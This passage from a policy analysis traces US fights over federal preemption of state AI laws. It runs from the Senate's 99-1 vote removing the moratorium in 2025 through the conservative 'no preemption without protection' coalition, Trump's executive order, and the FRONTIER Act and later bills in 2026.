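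Religious groups helped opposition to the moratorium reach both parties. In late June the president of the National Association of Evangelicals (2025) joined other faith leaders in asking Congress to remove the moratorium and to stop using broadband money to keep states from regulating AI. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) quotes Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, who thought the breadth of the opposition, which included the Teamsters, the NAACP and the evangelicals, was the key to the moratorium's defeat.

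### From the deal to the vote

Late on Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz released their five-year compromise, which threatened to break up the opposition by drawing away one of the four Republicans.

Many organizations objected on Monday. More than 130 signed a letter arguing, as EPIC did, that the burden test would undo the new exemptions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collected other objections. The AFL-CIO, the labor federation, warned that the test could weaken even ordinary common-law claims for fraud or negligence. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had not consulted it. Songwriters of North America said that any moratorium would weaken protections for creators. That response must have been especially unwelcome to Blackburn, who had bargained on behalf of musicians.

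Conservatives were also unhappy with the text. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reports that Davis and Bannon told viewers lobbyists had put a "semi-truck sized" loophole in it, and that Bannon said he had called Blackburn himself. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* reports that a number of Republican governors and many House Republicans also objected. Meanwhile, Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

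Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday evening, less than 24 hours after making it. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. Markey and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, joined them.

The Senate was by then in a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before a budget bill passes. On the floor, Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and blamed its collapse on "outside interests", including China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators. Blackburn replied that states had passed laws on online privacy and AI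 imitations of artists after Congress had failed to do so.

Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios reported. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to remove the moratorium.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. His reasons are unclear. He opposed the budget bill as a whole and had announced on Sunday that he would not run again, so he was freer than most senators to vote as he liked. But someone with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that the vote may have been a mistake.

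### What the 99–1 vote measures

The 99 votes against the moratorium are weak evidence of how many senators opposed preemption, since its own sponsor cast one of them. He had suggested a voice vote, which would have produced no tally. Opponents had feared that Thune would quietly restore the provision in a final package of amendments, and Blackburn may have requested a recorded vote to make that harder.

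By 4 a.m., voting for the moratorium would also have gained its supporters nothing. The Senate passed the whole bill later that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. One more Republican defection would have defeated it. Some conservatives had been uneasy about voting for the bill if it included the moratorium, so Republican leaders had a strong reason to drop the provision, whatever they thought of state AI laws.

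A better measure is the likely vote on the compromise if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Hawley, Paul, Johnson and the 47 Democrats would have made 50 votes against, and an amendment fails on a tie. Collins could have made it 51, if she disliked the compromise as much as the original. Cruz said his version would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. He might well have won, but it is doubtful that he would have won easily. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbied against the moratorium, told Woolf that in the early hours everyone realized "the votes weren't there". Both men could be right, because Blackburn had changed sides by then.

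Alvarez, writing for the Center for American Progress in November 2025, attributes the defeat to the way Cruz fitted the text to the budget rules and to drafting so vague that it reached further than he admitted. She denies that almost all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws. The center had fought the moratorium and could have claimed the 99 votes as a mandate, which makes her reading more credible. (House Republicans were then trying again, though, so she also had a reason to warn her allies against complacency.)

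Good evidence supports her view. The budget rules led to the broadband condition, which alarmed senators from rural states. Putting the moratorium in Trump's bill also made it very hard for any Democrat to support it. A consultant to the opponents told Obsolete that this was a miscalculation by the industry, because prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had helped it defeat a California AI safety bill the year before. A separate bill might have won some Democratic votes, but outside reconciliation it would have needed 60 Senate votes.

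But the budget rules explain only part of the opposition. The attorneys general, the 260 legislators and Greene all objected to the House version, before Cruz attached broadband money to it. The burden test that turned many groups against the compromise was also unrelated to the budget, and Cruz could have left it out.

Others took the vote as a judgment on the policy. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls it a "clear rejection" of federal efforts to impose the ten-year moratorium. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) that it reflected how unpopular the moratorium was with voters and with state leaders of both parties. Both statements are fair about the moratorium but would be wrong about preemption in general. When Blackburn withdrew from the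 deal, she said that Congress could not block state laws "until" it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. In March 2026 she released a draft AI bill that would override conflicting state laws (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

A small number of Republicans probably refused to suspend state laws while Congress had no replacement for them, and the rest of the party would not risk the budget bill to overrule them. Thierer told AP that conservative hostility to the large technology companies was "the differentiating factor". That seems right about the Republicans who first opposed the moratorium, but much less so about the dozens who voted with them at 4 a.m. Cruz was soon threatening to bring the measure back, according to Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation*, and Guthrie said that House Republicans would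 keep working for preemption.

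## The terms set for any later federal override of state AI laws

Cruz and Guthrie both meant to try again, so the conservatives who had fought the moratorium had to decide what they would accept instead. In early September 2025, Littlejohn brought members of the Signal group together with newer allies as the "Conservative AI Policy Coalition". They planned a shared statement of principles with the message "no preemption without protection". Littlejohn explains this to mean that Congress may override state AI laws only to the extent that it passes its own strong protections for families, workers and communities.

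Under this position, Congress may override the states, but only on certain terms. Until Congress met them, the coalition would push for state laws, such as ones to keep children away from AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or a romantic partner). These laws would probably also help the coalition in Washington, because each one adds to what Congress would have to replace.

The slogan could mean that federal protection must cover the same subject as the state laws it displaces, so that only a federal rule on chatbots could override state rules on chatbots. It could also mean that Congress may block state rules on one subject if it also passes a law on another. Littlejohn's explanation suggests the first reading but doesn't rule out the second.

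### The Alliance for a Better Future

A group chat was too informal for this work, so Littlejohn and Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns for children's online safety, designed the Alliance for a Better Future, which launched on March 23, 2026. Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million that year, several times American Compass's budget, on advertising and on lobbying in Washington and the states.

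American Compass influences the Alliance mainly through Littlejohn. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal that he chairs the Alliance's policy council, whose members come from nine organizations. Littlejohn describes American Compass as "very generous" in supporting that work.

When it launched, the Alliance published a poll in which 83 percent of voters were concerned about AI and 81 percent supported government guardrails to protect consumers and children. These results are useful for pressuring senators, but they don't show whether voters want Congress or the states to write the rules.

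### What would count as protection

The Alliance's agenda has three parts. For families, the Alliance wants to hold technology companies accountable for harm, put parents in control, and have classroom software designed for learning instead of engagement. For workers, it favors AI that adds to human labor, and it objects to companies passing their costs on to surrounding communities. The third part combines national security with federalism. These are more aims than terms, so a member of Congress could not tell from them whether a particular bill offered enough to satisfy the Alliance.

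The demands about children are much more specific. In November 2025 American Compass joined Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, Jonathan Haidt's group The Anxious Generation and others in recommending that only adults have access to humanlike chatbots. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reports that a chatbot would count as humanlike if its behavior could lead a person to believe it had "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires". Companies would have to take reasonable steps to verify users' ages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private citizens could all enforce the rule. Therapeutic chatbots might be exempt if regulators treated them like medical devices or a doctor supervised their use.

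The proposal resembles the GUARD Act, which Hawley and a bipartisan group of senators introduced in October 2025. That bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create new crimes for companies whose products solicit sexual content from children (Office of Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025)). The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, drafted a narrower bill for state legislatures. Its *Model Legislation* covers companion chatbots but not general-purpose ones, with the two distinguished by features such as unprompted messages to the user.

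ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) objects that bans on AI companions often cover ordinary chatbots too and so keep teenagers from legitimate uses. It recommends better parental controls instead. Institute for Family Studies' *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China*, which supports the GUARD Act, largely agrees about the scope. It says the act's ban would cover ChatGPT in its form at the time, and that companies would have to strip humanlike features from any chatbot they offered to minors. American Compass's definition seems about as broad, since many people have believed that an ordinary chatbot had feelings. The EPPC model is narrower and therefore easier to defend, though a company could escape it more easily by calling its companion an assistant.

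Josh Hawley proposed the most concrete terms for workers and communities. In his keynote at American Compass's gala in June 2026, he said, "Left to itself, artificial intelligence will not choose moral liberty," and asked Republicans to choose between the party "of the boardroom" and the party of the worker, the family and the small town. The passages his office published in *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026) do not mention preemption. A week after the speech, he published *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (Hawley, 2026), an essay that shares much of the speech's text and adds policy. He would give workers rights over how their employers use AI and reserve some jobs for people, including dispensing medication and arguing in court. He supports technology that helps truck drivers but not technology that replaces them. Companies could build no more data centers until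 they agreed to supply their own power, protect household electricity rates and safeguard local water.

Hawley was speaking for himself, and he did not offer to accept preemption in exchange for any of these measures. His list does suggest that Congress would find it much easier to meet the coalition's demands on protecting children than on protecting workers. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 in spring 2026, while reserving jobs for humans would divide Republicans badly.

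### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. Axios reported that several versions were circulating, from a limited override to one that copied California's new law on advanced AI. The California version would at least have replaced state rules with federal ones, but it would not obviously have helped children. The leaders of both Armed Services committees were wary of adding any version. Governors Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed overriding the states, and Markey and Warren urged Senate Democrats to vote against a defense bill that contained a moratorium.

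Congress left the provision out of the 2026 defense bill. The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) credits a coalition of Republicans with the outcome, although Trump had specifically asked for the provision. Republican resistance surely mattered, but so did the Democrats, because a defense bill needs their votes in the Senate. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* reported that by the time lawmakers published the final text, Trump was preparing an executive order with the same goal.

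Trump signed the executive order on December 11. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed federal agencies to pressure the states. The Justice Department was to sue over state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" ones and declare the states that had them ineligible for BEAD money, which revived Cruz's broadband condition without a vote in Congress. The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission were to look for ways to override state rules under their existing powers.

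The order offered no federal protection in return, so it failed the coalition's condition under any interpretation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group outside the conservative coalition, likewise complained that it attacked state safeguards "without any replacement at the federal level". CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* notes one concession to people worried about children: unlike a leaked draft, the final text disclaimed any intention to seek preemption of state child-safety laws. *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the order does not keep that promise. The dispute is partly about scope, since the exemption limited what the White House would ask Congress to pass but not whom the Justice Department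 could sue.

The order has achieved less than either side expected. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) found that only the Justice Department had met its March 2026 deadline, and that by late June Commerce had published neither its list nor its broadband notice. The Justice Department's one success was in Colorado, where it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the state's AI act. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, a court then blocked it, and legislators moved to replace the act with a narrower one. Few of Littlejohn's allies probably objected, because they also disliked the act. Jung notes that a lawsuit can challenge only one statute at a time, and that the government will find it harder to succeed where no company sues first.

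### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". Its National Policy Framework also recommended measures to protect children, making it the first attempt at preemption to offer families something in return.

The Alliance launched three days later, and its chief executive, Janet Kelly, said it would fight companies that wanted Washington to write "the rules their way, while eliminating state protections". The Washington Stand wrote that the framework might raise more concerns than it resolved. Hawley wanted Congress to start with a law against chatbots that target minors. At an event that week, he said he doubted Congress would agree on anything if it could not pass even that (Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026)).

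They now objected to how much protection was being offered and whether it would come before or after preemption. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that Congress should pass federal standards before it considers preemption, because Americans will not adopt AI they distrust and the country that gets its technology into use will win. Passing protections first is the safest way to enforce the coalition's condition, but it removes the industry's main reason for supporting them, which is getting preemption in return.

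By June the White House was reportedly considering a package deal in which technology companies would support several online safety bills and Congress would override some state AI laws.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. The draft would have overridden state rules "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years. States could still have enforced generally applicable laws and laws on how companies offer AI products and how people use them. A state law keeping minors off companion chatbots would therefore probably have survived under the draft, though it would not have under the House moratorium. The draft's distinction between developing AI models and using them is roughly the one the Clean Air Act makes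 between building cars and driving them.

In return, the draft set federal rules on catastrophic risk from the most advanced ("frontier") models. It also included whistleblower protections, measures against fraud, and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. That duty was the clearest provision for workers in any of these attempts, though it would not have prevented job losses. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three existing state laws on frontier developers.

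Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labor and civil society groups found reasons to oppose the draft. Even Anthropic wanted courts to read the preemption narrowly. Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office still promised a uniform national standard on those subjects, but the bill would override less state law than the draft would have.

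The Alliance called it "a serious step forward" and praised its "targeted, risk-based approach", in a statement quoted in Lori Trahan's office's *What They’re Saying*. This is the best evidence of what the coalition's condition means in practice. The sponsors described nothing in the bill for children who use chatbots or for workers who lose jobs, yet the Alliance welcomed it. That makes sense if protection only has to match the subject of the override, since the bill replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with fairly strict federal ones and left most other state laws alone. (Trahan's office chose the quotation, so the Alliance may have had reservations that the release left out.)

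### Protections that courts might strike down

The reported White House package would instead have traded preemption for online safety bills, and free-market critics opposed it. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, which Thierer co-wrote, calls it a bad deal for companies and the public. The Kids Online Safety Act would make platforms responsible for preventing harms as vague as "anxiety", and R Street expects them to respond by removing lawful speech. The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores check the age of every mobile user and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads anything. R Street argues that both bills violate the First Amendment and that companies would get only "Swiss cheese" preemption in exchange, with most state rules still in force.

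Brown (2026) makes a similar complaint in Reason about the GUARD Act, which would require anyone who uses a chatbot to prove their identity and would not let parents opt out.

The Institute for Family Studies relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify age. The decision helps the institute's case, but it concerned material that states may already keep from children. Minors have a right to receive most of what a chatbot writes, and in 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling them violent video games. A rule limited to companions that simulate romance or encourage self-harm has a decent chance in court, much better than an age check for every app or every chatbot. A federal judge blocked Texas's age-check law for app stores in December 2025.

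R Street treats this as a reason to refuse the trade, but for the coalition it is more a reason to draft the law carefully. If a court struck down the protections and left the preemption standing, families would lose their state laws and get nothing in return. Congress could prevent that by making the override lapse if the protections are struck down, or by passing the protections first, as Heritage wants. The objection is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, whose safeguards do not depend on checking anyone's age.

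### Whether a short override still blocks too much

Many defenders of state authority rejected the June draft even though it was narrower and shorter than the moratorium. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. Carson told Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Just Security cites nearly 100 state measures in 38 states as evidence that legislators find existing law inadequate, and concludes that leaving states only their generally applicable laws is not enough.

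Three years is a long time in AI policy. About that much time passed between ChatGPT's release and Trump's executive order, and hardly any legislator in late 2022 would have thought to regulate AI companions. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* defends a temporary override much as supporters had defended the moratorium, arguing that it would give Congress time and small companies relief. That argument is more persuasive when the same bill contains federal rules, but only if those rules take effect promptly. A new regulator might need 18 months to get started, leaving neither state nor federal rules in force for half of a three-year override. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute therefore asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements are ready.

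Most of these critics seem to object more to the breadth of an override than to the idea of one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. After the revision, he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Foushee's objection would rule out even a well-matched trade, such as replacing a state's rule on catastrophic risk with a stronger federal one that is already working. It is hard to see why the weaker state rule should stay in force in that case.

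By December 2026 the leading bills in Congress no longer tied federal protections to an override of stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models. They easily pass the coalition's test, since they would protect people without taking stronger laws away from the states. But only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's new version.

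Free-market groups still want the override. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) insists that a federal framework is worth having only if it preempts state law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to keep the new Congress's AI bills modest. This may overestimate the administration's preference for light regulation. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Trump may therefore object less to the federal rules than to leaving stronger state laws in force beside them.
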